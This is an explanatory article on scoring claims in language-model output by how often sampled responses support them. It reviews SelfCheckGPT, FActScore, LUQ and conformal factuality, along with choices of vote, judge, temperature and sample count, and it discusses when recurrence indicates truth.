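# Scoring claims in model-generated text by how often they recur across sampled responses

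## What is being scored, and where the idea came from

A large language model writes text by predicting one small piece after another, and the result is fluent whether or not it is true. A long factual answer, such as a biography, usually mixes correct statements with invented ones. Frequency scoring helps tell them apart without consulting an outside source. An evaluator runs the same prompt through the same model several more times, then scores each statement in the first answer by the share of new answers that support it. A birth date that changes from run to run, for example, scores low. The method needs only the model's text, so it also works on commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect.

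One score is enough for some questions, but others need a score for each statement in the answer. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2025) contrasts a question about who wrote the novel *1984*, which has one answer that is either right or wrong, with the question "Who is George Orwell?". Answering the latter takes many statements, and some may be right while others are not.

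A single true-or-false verdict on a whole response works poorly for biographies. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, counted about 35 separate facts in an average ChatGPT biography. If each had a 95% chance of being true, independently of the rest, only about one biography in six would be free of error. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, found that only about a quarter of the GPT-4 biographies they checked were entirely correct. A verdict that requires every fact to be correct would therefore reject most answers. It would also treat very unequal answers alike. In an example from Min and colleagues, a biography with 66.7% of its facts supported and one with 10.0% both score zero. Reporting the percentage distinguishes the two, but readers still have to find out which facts are wrong.

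### Claims and their truth labels

Frequency scoring rates claims, which are small statements extracted from a longer response that a reader can judge true or false individually. Min and colleagues call them atomic facts, and Mohri and Hashimoto call them sub-claims. One sentence in the FActScore data, which says that Ylona Garcia appeared in three television programmes, breaks into eight claims. Annotators found support in Wikipedia for four of them, including her appearance in *ASAP*, but not for her appearances in the other two programmes. They marked the remaining two claims, that each of those programmes is a television show, as irrelevant because her appearances in them were unsupported. Supported and unsupported facts appeared together in 40% of ChatGPT's sentences.

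A language model usually splits the answer into claims, and people do not always agree with how it does this. The annotators for FActScore started from a model's list of facts, split 18% of them further and merged 34%. The number of claims in an answer therefore depends partly on how the answer is split.

To test any scoring function, researchers need to know which claims are true. Min and colleagues asked freelance fact-checkers whether English Wikipedia supported each claim, at a cost of about $4 per biography. When two fact-checkers labelled the same text, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on which model wrote it. A claim that Wikipedia doesn't support is not necessarily false. When the researchers searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims about little-known people, they found support for three, including the title of a memoir that Wikipedia did not mention.

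Because human checking is slow, they also built an automatic version, which retrieves passages from the person's Wikipedia page and asks a language model whether the claim is true. Its best variants came within 2 percentage points of the human figure for the share of supported facts, but mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in that average. The labels were less accurate for individual claims, and ChatGPT as the checker mostly erred by labeling unsupported facts as supported. A test of frequency scoring depends on the individual labels, so some of a score's apparent error may be error in the labels.

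Mohri and Hashimoto labeled claims by hand after finding extensive errors in earlier work that used crowd workers. They sorted claims into factual, subjective, unverifiable and false, and counted the first two as correct. Labeling by hand limited them to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. Larger studies use a model to label claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare the claims in answers to 900 prompts with the matching Wikipedia articles.

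### Entailment and random decoding

These labels are based on entailment. One text entails another when the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. For example, a reference work that says Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, entails that he was born in Kentucky, but not the reverse. Mohri and Hashimoto define a correct claim as one that the reference entails.

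Frequency scoring uses the same entailment relation but replaces the encyclopedia with further responses sampled from the model itself. The central question about the method is whether this replacement is reasonable. A sampled response counts as support if it entails the claim, but it may also contradict the claim or be silent on it. Researchers detect these relations either by asking a large language model or with a small classifier trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of sorting pairs of texts into entailment, contradiction and neither.

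The sampled responses must be able to differ. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so repeating it yields the same answer and adds no information. Random decoding draws a token according to the probabilities, after adjusting them with a temperature, *T*. It raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one, so lowering the temperature favors the more probable tokens. Suppose a model gives 1942 a probability of 80% as a birth year and 1943 the other 20%. At *T* = 1, the draws follow those figures. At *T* = 0.5, the odds in favor of 1942 rise from 4:1 to 16:1, and 1943 turns up in about 6% of draws. As *T* approaches zero, 1943 disappears. A claim's frequency therefore depends on the temperature used to sample the responses.

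### Yardsticks for a score

The commonest measure of a scoring function is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple reading:

AUROC = Pr(score of a random true claim > score of a random false claim),

with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, measures performance on one class at a time. To catch false claims, for example, an analyst sorts the claims from most to least suspicious and flags them from the top. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of all false claims flagged so far. AUPRC averages precision over every level of recall. *ChainUQ* (2026) notes that it is especially informative when one class is much larger than the other. A random ordering gives an AUPRC equal to the class's share of the data, so if 73% of the claims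 are false, a score of 0.73 is no better than chance.

Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, while calibration depends on their values. A score is calibrated when, among claims with a score of 0.8, about 80% are true. If two true claims score 0.99 and 0.98 and two false claims score 0.95 and 0.94, AUROC is 1 because every true claim outranks every false one. But if the scores are read as probabilities, about 97% of the claims should be true, and only half are. Someone who trusts every claim scoring above 0.9 would accept both false ones. If all four claims instead scored 0.5, calibration would be perfect, but AUROC would drop to 0.5 because the scores would no longer separate true claims from false ones.

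Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses a similar toy case to argue for reporting both ranking and calibration, and criticises earlier work for mostly measuring ranking. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC, partly because agreement among a few samples is such a coarse measure. With five samples, a count of supporting responses can take only six values. Ranking does seem the fairer first test of such a count. But anyone who reads "four out of five" as an 80% chance that a claim is true is relying on calibration, which may be poor. On biographies and short factual essays from five models, Bouchard and colleagues found most claim-level scores at best moderately calibrated.

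### From majority votes to claims

The idea of trusting what recurs came into language modelling through arithmetic and commonsense questions. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning before answering. Their method, self-consistency, samples many solutions to the same question and picks the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. One problem asks how far apart Henry's two stops are on a 60-mile bicycle trip if he stops first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding produced 40, while two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, by different reasoning. With 40 samples, self-consistency raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

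Wang and colleagues hypothesized that sound lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. They also noticed that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer rose and fell with accuracy, and suggested using it to estimate uncertainty. Frequency scoring developed more from this observation than from the vote. Agreement is easy to count when two solutions both end in "25", but harder to count in open text, since two biographies almost never match word for word. Wang and colleagues noted that the approach could extend to open text given a good measure of whether two generations agree or contradict each other.

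Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, tested five such measures, scoring one sentence at a time. To avoid obscure people, they drew 238 subjects from the longest fifth of the articles in a Wikipedia biography dataset. For each subject, they had GPT-3 write the passage to be scored at temperature 0 and 20 more at temperature 1.0 for comparison. The scored passages contained 1,908 sentences, of which human annotators judged 39.9% majorly inaccurate, 33.1% inaccurate in some detail and 27.0% accurate.

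The most successful variant prompted a language model to judge whether each sampled passage supported the sentence, then averaged the answers to get the score. Another variant used an NLI classifier, and a third used BERTScore, a measure of similarity in wording and meaning. The comparison method used GPT-3's own token probabilities, on the theory that a model assigns lower probability to words it is making up. The results below are AUPRC values multiplied by 100. The last column covers the harder task of finding the majorly inaccurate sentences after removing entirely invented passages.

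| Method | Inaccurate sentences | Accurate sentences | Major errors, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 72.96 | 27.04 | 29.72 |
| Token probabilities, sentence average | 83.21 | 53.97 | 38.89 |
| Token probabilities, least likely token | 87.51 | 50.46 | 35.88 |
| SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore | 81.96 | 44.23 | 45.96 |
| SelfCheckGPT with NLI | 92.50 | 66.08 | 45.17 |
| SelfCheckGPT with a prompted model | 93.42 | 67.09 | 53.19 |

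The 93.42 is less impressive than it looks, since random order already gets 72.96. The middle column is better evidence. Prompting a model to compare passages scored 67 at detecting accurate sentences, compared with 54 for the best use of token probabilities and 27 for chance. In the last column, which excludes the wholly invented passages, even the best variant is far from reliable. The gain also depends heavily on how agreement is measured and did not come from sampling alone, since the BERTScore variant used the same 20 samples and did worse than token probabilities in the first two columns.

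A third of the sentences were wrong only in some detail, yet the main test put them in the same class as complete fabrications. Manakul and colleagues acknowledged that one sentence can contain both true and false information, and pointed to the smaller units used in FActScore. Min and colleagues had already tried checking those units, called atomic facts, against sampled responses, as a baseline in an appendix. A model judged whether each sampled biography supported a fact, and the majority decided the label. The method did poorly, scoring 66.0 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, for finding unsupported facts in InstructGPT biographies. Calling every fact unsupported would have scored 71.4, and the best method with access to Wikipedia scored 83.2. Min and colleagues suspected that their data, which included many little-known people, was harder than that of Manakul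 and colleagues. A majority verdict also discards information, since it treats 11 supporting samples out of 20 the same as 20 out of 20.

Mohri and Hashimoto kept the count as the score, called it frequency scoring, and credited both self-consistency and SelfCheckGPT. They sampled five further responses at temperature 1.0 and had GPT-4 count how many contained each claim. They scored every claim so that they could delete the least certain ones until the remaining answer met a chosen standard of correctness, a procedure known as conformal filtering.

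*IUQ* (2026), a newer method for long answers, still starts with the share of sampled responses that entail a claim, then adjusts it for errors earlier in the text. Bouchard and colleagues also found that scoring claims worked better than scoring sentences in all ten of their pairings of model and dataset. For biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, comparing claims with ten sampled responses gave an AUROC of 0.794, against 0.678 for sentences. The comparison is not exact, because the claim test left out subjective statements that the sentence test kept, and because one false claim is enough to make a whole sentence count as false. The grader accepted 72.3% of the claims in those biographies but only 46.2% of the sentences.

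## How a frequency score is computed

A frequency score is an average of votes. Each sampled response votes on each claim in the original response, and the claim's score is the mean of its votes. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the prompt once to get the original response.
2. Split the original response into claims.
3. Run the same prompt *m* more times with random decoding to get the sampled responses *r*₁, …, *r*ₘ.
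4. Judge each claim against each sampled response.
5. Average the votes.

In symbols, the score of a claim *c* is

s(c) = (1/m) × [v(c, r₁) + v(c, r₂) + … + v(c, rₘ)],

where v(c, rⱼ) is the vote of sample *j*. A signed vote is +1 if the sample supports the claim, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. An unsigned vote is 1 for support and 0 for anything else. Signed scores therefore run from −1 to 1 and unsigned scores from 0 to 1. A claim's signed score equals its unsigned score minus the share of samples that contradict it, so the two differ only when at least one sample contradicts the claim.

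The original response is not counted as a vote, because it would support all of its own claims. Counting it would raise their scores without changing the order of any two claims with the same number of votes.

### The scorer that Mohri and Hashimoto tested

Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 for every step. They told it to break the answer into small, independent claims without adding information. Current models seem fairly reliable at this. Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers, and found that one misstated the answer and that three claims were missing. Another 13 were accurate but made no sense without the surrounding text. Such claims are a problem for frequency scoring because the judge in step 4 is given each claim without its original context, so it may be unclear who "he" refers to.

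Mohri and Hashimoto then called GPT-4 once for each of their five samples, giving it the whole list of claims and the text of that sample. They told it to return a number for every claim, without explanation: 1 if the text supported the claim, −1 if it contradicted the claim and 0 if it was unrelated. They ran the splitting and judging prompts at temperature 0.

Their paper describes the score as the number of samples that contain the claim, which suggests unsigned votes, but their prompt collects signed votes. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) uses a nearly identical prompt and explicitly describes averaging the signed votes over five responses. A claim that three samples support and two omit therefore scores 0.6, the same as it would with unsigned votes.

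Neither version separates claims very finely. Five samples allow only six unsigned scores, so at least five claims in an answer with 25 must share a score. Mohri and Hashimoto broke these ties with the model's stated confidence, which they collected in the same call that split the answer into claims. The prompt defined 1 as an obvious fact, such as that the earth is round, and 0 as something very obscure, such as the birthday of a little-known person. They added a tiny amount of random noise to break any remaining ties.

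The scorer they tested ranks claims by frequency and breaks ties by stated confidence. Their results for "frequency scoring" come from that combination, so someone who implements only the average may not get exactly the same performance.

### Four claims and five samples

Signed and unsigned votes can disagree. Suppose, for example, that a model writes a biography of a botanist and an evaluator draws five more samples. All five call her a botanist. Two give her birth year as 1942, as the original does, one gives 1943, one gives 1944, and one gives no year. The true year is 1943. Only one sample mentions a term she spent teaching in Leeds, which is true but minor. All five repeat a popular misconception that she discovered the orchid named after her.

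| Claim in the original | True? | Support | Contradict | Silent | Signed score | Unsigned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a botanist | Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| She was born in 1942 | No | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| She taught for a term in Leeds | Yes | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| She discovered the orchid | No | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The birth year ranks above the teaching post under unsigned scores and below it under signed scores. A rule that keeps claims with an unsigned score above 0.3 would keep the wrong year and delete the true detail, while a rule that keeps claims with a signed score above 0.1 would do the opposite. Signed votes do better here only because the example makes the year wrong. If 1942 were correct and the model had invented the post in Leeds, unsigned votes would give the better order. The choice depends on whether contradiction is a stronger sign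 of error than omission, which is an empirical question.

Each version also loses information. A signed score of 0 can mean that the samples are evenly split or that none of them mentions the claim. An unsigned score of 0.4 from five samples can mean that the other three contradict the claim or that they leave it out.

The claims about the botanist and the orchid tie under any choice of vote, because the samples provide the same evidence for both. With the tie-breaking rule, their order would depend on the model's stated confidence in each.

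A claim's score also depends on its wording. If the original had said that she was born in the 1940s, the samples with 1942, 1943 and 1944 would all have supported it, giving a score of 0.8 under either vote. Vaguer claims are easier to support, so how a model phrases or splits its claims can change their scores even when the samples stay the same.

The prompt also affects how often samples fail to mention a claim. *LUQ* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) asked for biographies that began with the person's birth and included education, career milestones and awards. Responses to this prompt should overlap more in the topics they cover than responses to a bare request for a biography, so an omission should be a little more informative. But a biography of 200 to 300 words still has to omit most of the person's life.

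### How to count silence

An evaluator can replace whole votes with probabilities. An NLI classifier gives each pair of texts three probabilities that sum to one: pₑ for entailment, p_c for contradiction and the rest for neutral, which covers silence. Bouchard and colleagues compared three ways of turning these into a vote between 0 and 1:

- **Entailment** uses pₑ, so silence counts against a claim as much as contradiction does.
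- **Non-contradiction** uses 1 − p_c, so silence counts as much as support.
- **Entailment with the neutral class left out** uses pₑ / (pₑ + p_c), which considers only how the two remaining classes compare.

Suppose a sample doesn't mention the post in Leeds, and the classifier gives 2% to entailment, 1% to contradiction and 97% to neutral. The entailment vote is 0.02 and the non-contradiction vote is 0.99. With the neutral class left out, the vote is 0.67. If the two small probabilities are swapped, the first two votes change by only 0.01, but the third falls to 0.33. So when the neutral class is left out, a tiny difference that may mean nothing can greatly change the vote of a sample that doesn't mention the post.

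Zhang and colleagues nevertheless based LUQ (long-text uncertainty quantification) on this third option, reasoning that neutral sentences generally do not affect how factual a response is. They also preferred entailment to contradiction because a response can avoid contradicting a sentence simply by being irrelevant to it. That is a good argument for entailment when the neutral class is kept. When it is dropped, the two remaining probabilities sum to one, so using contradiction instead of entailment only reverses the scale.

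LUQ's sentence scores are therefore closely related to those of the NLI variant of SelfCheckGPT. Manakul and colleagues also left out the neutral class, but they averaged the probability of contradiction. With the same classifier, one score is exactly one minus the other. LUQ also treats each response in turn as the one under test and averages the results into a single uncertainty for the whole question. On GPT-4 biographies, that uncertainty had a correlation of −0.60 with the share of supported facts, compared with −0.53 for SelfCheckGPT. These figures describe whole answers and do not show how well either method ranks individual claims.

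Bouchard and colleagues did test the ranking of claims, using ten samples per answer. The AUROC values below are for biographies.

| Model that wrote the biographies | Entailment | Neutral class left out | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

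Plain entailment also did best for all five models on short factual essays about science and geography, though by smaller margins. Its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.72, compared with 0.62 to 0.66 for non-contradiction. Whether a response mentions a claim at all is evidently informative, since non-contradiction, which counts a missing claim as fully supported, does worst. A model that knows a fact about someone is presumably more likely to mention it again.

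Plain entailment is not better for every use of the scores. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o biographies, leaving out the neutral class gave slightly better calibration. When Bouchard and colleagues averaged the claim scores into one score per essay, non-contradiction tracked the essay's accuracy better than entailment.

These results nearly settle the choice between signed and unsigned votes. An unsigned vote corresponds to entailment, while a signed vote corresponds to pₑ − p_c, which ranks claims in the same order as the average of the entailment and non-contradiction votes. Bouchard and colleagues tested entailment and non-contradiction separately but did not test their average. Entailment's better performance is a reason to start with unsigned votes, but a mixture of two signals can outperform both.

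### Who judges support

Manakul and colleagues found that their language-model judge slightly outperformed their NLI classifier on sentences, and the gap was similar for whole biographies. They averaged the sentence scores of each GPT-3 biography and compared the result with human ratings. With 20 samples, the correlation was 0.78 when ChatGPT was the judge and 0.74 with the classifier. With only four samples, ChatGPT still reached 0.76, which was higher than the classifier's result with 20.

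However, the comparison changes both the model and the treatment of samples that don't address the sentence. ChatGPT had to answer yes or no to whether a sample supported the sentence, so a sample that didn't address it should have received a "no". The classifier's score left out the neutral class, which covers such samples. Some of ChatGPT's lead may therefore come from this difference in scoring, particularly since Bouchard and colleagues later found that plain entailment works better than leaving out the neutral class.

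A language model also has to be capable enough to act as a judge. GPT-3 could judge its own biographies, with a correlation of 0.73 from four samples, but smaller GPT-3 models and LLaMA failed in early trials. In 2023, Manakul and colleagues considered the classifier the most practical choice because it came close to the best accuracy with much less computation. Both kinds of judge have improved since then.

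A judge can give different verdicts on the same task. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated judging tasks and measured how often the verdict changed. The flip rate for GPT-4o mini was 13.3% at temperature 1 and 2.8% at temperature 0. For GPT-4.1 mini, it fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%, and it stayed at 50% on one of the 29 questions. Small numerical variations in the provider's systems probably cause the remaining flips. Running the judge at temperature 0, as Mohri and Hashimoto did, is sensible but does not guarantee repeatable votes.

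The judge's prompt may affect its verdicts more than its temperature does. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), the same model gave different verdicts under different prompts, while temperature had a relatively minor effect. The prompt had the largest effect on a task that required some implicit computation instead of direct matching. Both studies had judges assess answers in general. Comparing a claim with a passage may be easier, so the studies' error rates do not carry over directly.

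Judge errors pull frequency scores toward the middle of the range on average. Suppose the judge gets each unsigned vote wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the sample supports the claim. A claim that every sample supports will then score 0.9 on average, and a claim that no sample supports will score 0.1. With five samples, there is a 41% chance that at least one vote is wrong, and each wrong vote moves the score by 0.2. A signed score moves by 0.4 if the judge mistakes support for contradiction.

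More samples will average out these random errors, but not errors that recur. A judge that lacks the information that the Sorbonne is in Paris may repeatedly classify "she studied at the Sorbonne" as not supporting "she studied in Paris". The claim would then score low even though the samples support it.

### Whole samples or closest matches

So far the judge has compared each claim with a whole sampled response, but a classifier may be less accurate on long passages than on short ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried LUQ-Pair, a variant that compares a sentence with every sentence in the sample and keeps the highest entailment score. On biographies written by six models, this strengthened the correlation between uncertainty and factual accuracy for every model, though often only slightly. The correlation went from −0.851 to −0.861 for Gemini 1.0 Pro, and from −0.776 to −0.805 for Tulu-2-70B,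 the largest gain.

LUQ-Atomic, a variant that splits the original response into atomic facts and compares them with whole samples, helped more, reaching −0.872 and −0.836 for the same two models. Zhang and colleagues warned that the comparison might be unfair because the tool that measured factual accuracy also used ChatGPT to split the text into facts.

Bouchard and colleagues got a less favorable result for matching when they ranked individual sentences. On biographies by GPT-4o mini, the best matching method had an AUROC of 0.620, against 0.695 for the best method that compared sentences with whole samples. Comparison with whole samples also did better for the other four models. On the factual essays, the two approaches performed almost equally. The two studies used different classifiers and measured different things, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but together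 they give little reason to prefer matching.

Matching may fail partly because a sentence loses its context when taken out of a sample. The classifier can't identify who moved or where from "He moved there in 1950" alone. Taking the highest of many scores also gives the classifier many chances to find support by mistake. This problem is worse for non-contradiction, because almost any sample contains an unrelated sentence that doesn't contradict the claim, so the highest score will be close to 1 whether or not the claim is true. This probably explains why matching by non-contradiction had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.50 on the essays, which is no better than guessing.

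### Temperature

Lowering the temperature raises the scores of claims the model already makes most often. In the earlier example, the share of samples that give 1942 as the birth year rises from 80% to about 94% as the temperature falls from 1 to 0.5. The chance that all five samples support "born in 1942" then rises from 33% to 74%. The score rises whether or not 1942 is correct. A cut-off chosen at one temperature may therefore be wrong at another.

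Manakul and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, as did Mohri and Hashimoto, while Zhang and colleagues used 0.7. Cherian and colleagues report a temperature of 5, which is probably a misprint, since 5 is also their number of samples and OpenAI's interface accepts temperatures only up to 2.

For long answers, the most direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who varied the temperature for biographies by GPT-3.5, Yi-34B and Vicuna-33B. LUQ's correlation with factual accuracy was weaker at low temperatures, where the samples were too alike to reveal much. It strengthened as the temperature rose, then leveled off and in some cases weakened. They suspected that very diverse samples leave too many sentences without support, including true ones. Bouchard and colleagues used a single temperature and caution that another might have changed their results.

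The newer tests mostly use questions with short answers, and they disagree on the best temperature. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), SelfCheckGPT's AUROC on a small Llama model's answers to trivia questions rose from 0.842 at temperature 0.6 to 0.862 at 0.8 and 0.874 at 1.0. But after the model had one kind of light fine-tuning, AUROC was highest at 0.8. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) found that detection with Mistral-7B generally worked best at temperatures around 0.5 and 1.0, and much less well at the extremes.

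*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) helps explain the disagreement. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2 generally reduced the number of questions on which all the samples meant the same thing, but it did not consistently improve AUROC. Extra diversity can reveal a model's uncertainty, but it can also add variation unrelated to error. Which effect was larger depended on the dataset.

A low temperature can make wrong answers look certain. *HACK* (2025) measured how much the meanings of sampled answers varied for Mistral models, and more of the wrong answers appeared certain at temperature 0.5 than at 1.0. Some still appeared certain at 1.0, so raising the temperature to that level does not remove the problem.

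Another option is to mix temperatures. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) compared sampling at a fixed temperature of 0.25 with sampling at several temperatures. Using several made the answers more varied and strengthened the link between consistency and correctness on a question-answering task. Since 0.25 is very low, some of that gain may come from including higher temperatures rather than from mixing them.

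For long answers, a value between 0.7 and 1.0 is a reasonable starting point. An evaluator with labelled examples can do better by testing a few values on the task.

### The number of samples and the cost

The remaining choice is the number of samples, *m*. More samples give a finer scale, because an unsigned score has *m* + 1 possible values and a signed score has 2*m* + 1. They also make the scores more accurate, as *IUQ* found for long answers, although Bouchard and colleagues saw little improvement beyond five samples. The computation required rises in proportion to *m*.

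Scoring an answer with *N* claims takes *m* extra responses, one call to split the original and *m* × *N* comparisons. With five samples and 25 claims, that is 125 comparisons. Mohri and Hashimoto put all the claims into one prompt for each sample, so judging took only five calls. Including the original response, the split and the samples, the total is 12 calls to GPT-4. However, a judge that misreads a sample could then get several votes wrong at once.

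Matching takes much more computation. If each sample also contains about *N* claims, comparing every claim in the response with every claim in the samples takes about *m* × *N*² comparisons, and a model must first split each sample into claims. The table gives the figures for ten samples and 25 claims. It assumes five claims per sentence, roughly the ratio Bouchard and colleagues observed.

| What the judge compares | Comparisons | For 10 samples and 25 claims |
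|---|---|---|
| Each sentence with each whole sample | m × number of sentences | 50 |
| Each sentence with every sentence in each sample | m × (number of sentences)² | 250 |
| Each claim with each whole sample | m × N | 250 |
| Each claim with every claim in each sample | m × N² | 6,250 |

Bouchard and colleagues left out claim-to-claim matching because 6,250 comparisons per prompt were too many at the scale of their study. A comparison by a small classifier costs far less than a call to a large language model, so the counts do not directly measure monetary cost.

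Using a judge that takes less compute doesn't reduce the compute needed to generate the samples. *Decoding Memories* (2025) reduces it by reusing text that repeats from one sample to the next. A lower temperature produces more repetition and so saves more compute, but a higher one is often better at capturing uncertainty. The paper uses a temperature of 0.8, chosen after testing the trade-off on short-answer questions.

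## Why repetition can be evidence of truth, and how strong it is

With unsigned votes and an error-free judge, a claim's frequency score is the share of sampled responses that support it. This share estimates *p*, the probability that this model, given this prompt at this temperature, writes something that entails the claim. Whether a high *p* is a sign of truth depends on why the model repeats the claim.

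The probability is the product of two others:

p = a × b

Here *a* is the chance that a response addresses the subject, and *b* is the chance that a response that does makes this claim instead of a rival one. Four of the five samples about the botanist gave a birth year, and two of those four gave 1942, so the estimates are a = 0.8, b = 0.5 and p = 0.4. For the term in Leeds, the estimates are a = 0.2, b = 1 and p = 0.2. The false birth year scores higher only because biographies nearly always give a birth year and seldom mention a short teaching post.

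Only *b* bears directly on truth, since *a* depends mostly on the prompt, the length of the answer and the prominence of the subject. An evaluator could estimate *b* alone by ignoring the samples that don't address the subject, which is roughly what leaving out the neutral class does. But the estimate for Leeds would then rest on a single sample. Having so few samples to count may partly explain why Bouchard and colleagues got better rankings when they counted silence against a claim. Any remaining advantage would have to come from *a*, which is informative if models tend to omit what they have not learned.

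### What has to hold

Repetition across sampled responses indicates truth if facts the model has learned recur, its errors are spread over many alternatives, and a claim's absence from a response is a sign that the model is uncertain about it.

The first assumption is the safest. Manakul and colleagues compare the openings "Lionel Messi is a" and "John Smith is a". Training data mentions Messi so often that the model gives "footballer" a high probability, while for John Smith it spreads the probability over many professions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower bound on the error rate for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no pattern in the data can predict. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training data, but an obscure person's may appear only in an obituary. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly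 once, a calibrated model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Errors about arbitrary facts also tend to vary between samples. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. If a model guessed evenly among all 365 dates, the chance that five samples would all repeat the wrong date in the original response would be about one in six trillion. Real guesses are less even, and 1 January looks like a default. But models usually bluff with a specific date, such as 30 September, when "sometime in autumn" would be more honest, and sampling exposes specific guesses more easily than vague ones.

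*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) gives an exact condition under which a frequent answer must be correct, for questions with one right answer. Suppose that no single wrong answer receives more than 1/*L* of the total probability the model gives to wrong answers. Then any answer with a probability above 1/*L* must be right. With *L* = 2, the threshold is one half. If a model's wrong guesses about a birthday are spread evenly over the 364 wrong dates, *L* is 364, and a date with a probability of just 1% must be correct. If all the errors fall on one wrong answer, *L* is 1, and no level of agreement is enough. The paper proposes measuring *L* on problems with known answers and then using the threshold elsewhere, which works only if errors scatter at least as widely in the new setting.

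Wrong answers often recur too. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, so it must have given one of these wrong answers at least five times. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a poor model of the task. The model processes the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. Models also copy misconceptions from their training data, like the one about the botanist's orchid. Errors with a systematic cause recur for the same reason that facts do. Even an ordinary claim may have few alternatives. If a biography says that someone never married, the only alternative is that they did.

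The third assumption depends on how developers train a model. Kalai and colleagues prove that when a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, abstaining is never the best strategy, so optimizing for such tests encourages guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini. But gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong. Whether a model abstains is therefore a useful signal only if the model sometimes does so. In a biography, a model may also leave out a fact just for lack of space.

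If a model were calibrated, the frequency of a claim would be stronger evidence that the claim is true. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes models toward a weak form of calibration, because a model without it could reduce its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can undo this. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The chat models that people score by frequency have gone through such training, so an evaluator can't assume that their frequencies are calibrated.

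### A direct test of the assumption

*The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* restates the general idea as hypotheses that can be tested statistically. The one closest to frequency scoring, Sim-Any, is that a correct response resembles the model's other responses, right or wrong, more than an incorrect one does. The researchers drew 30 responses to each prompt in eight datasets, covering question answering, summarization and the translation of questions into database queries. In all eight, correct responses were on average more similar to the other responses than incorrect ones were.

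The tendency is clearer over many questions than within one. On Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset, the researchers had to pool questions into groups of five or six before 60% of the groups showed a significant difference. The hypothesis also held less well for a model fine-tuned on database queries than for one given only a few examples. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning makes wrong answers less varied, which would weaken the second assumption. But the two models came from different families, so fine-tuning may not fully explain the difference. The test compared entire responses, mostly by shared words, so it supports scoring individual claims only by analogy.

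### Why samples are not independent witnesses

When five sampled responses agree on a claim, they seem to support it as five agreeing witnesses would. The classic argument for trusting agreement among many witnesses is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. If jurors vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of a five-person jury is right 68% of the time and the majority of a 101-person jury about 98% of the time, and with enough jurors the majority is almost certain to be right.

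Samples from one model don't provide this kind of evidence. Once the weights and the prompt are fixed, samples are independent only in the sense that one draw does not affect the next. They are like throws of a loaded die, where more throws give a better estimate of the loading. As the number of samples grows, the most common answer converges on the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is right. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, a majority of 101 samples is right in about 2% of trials.

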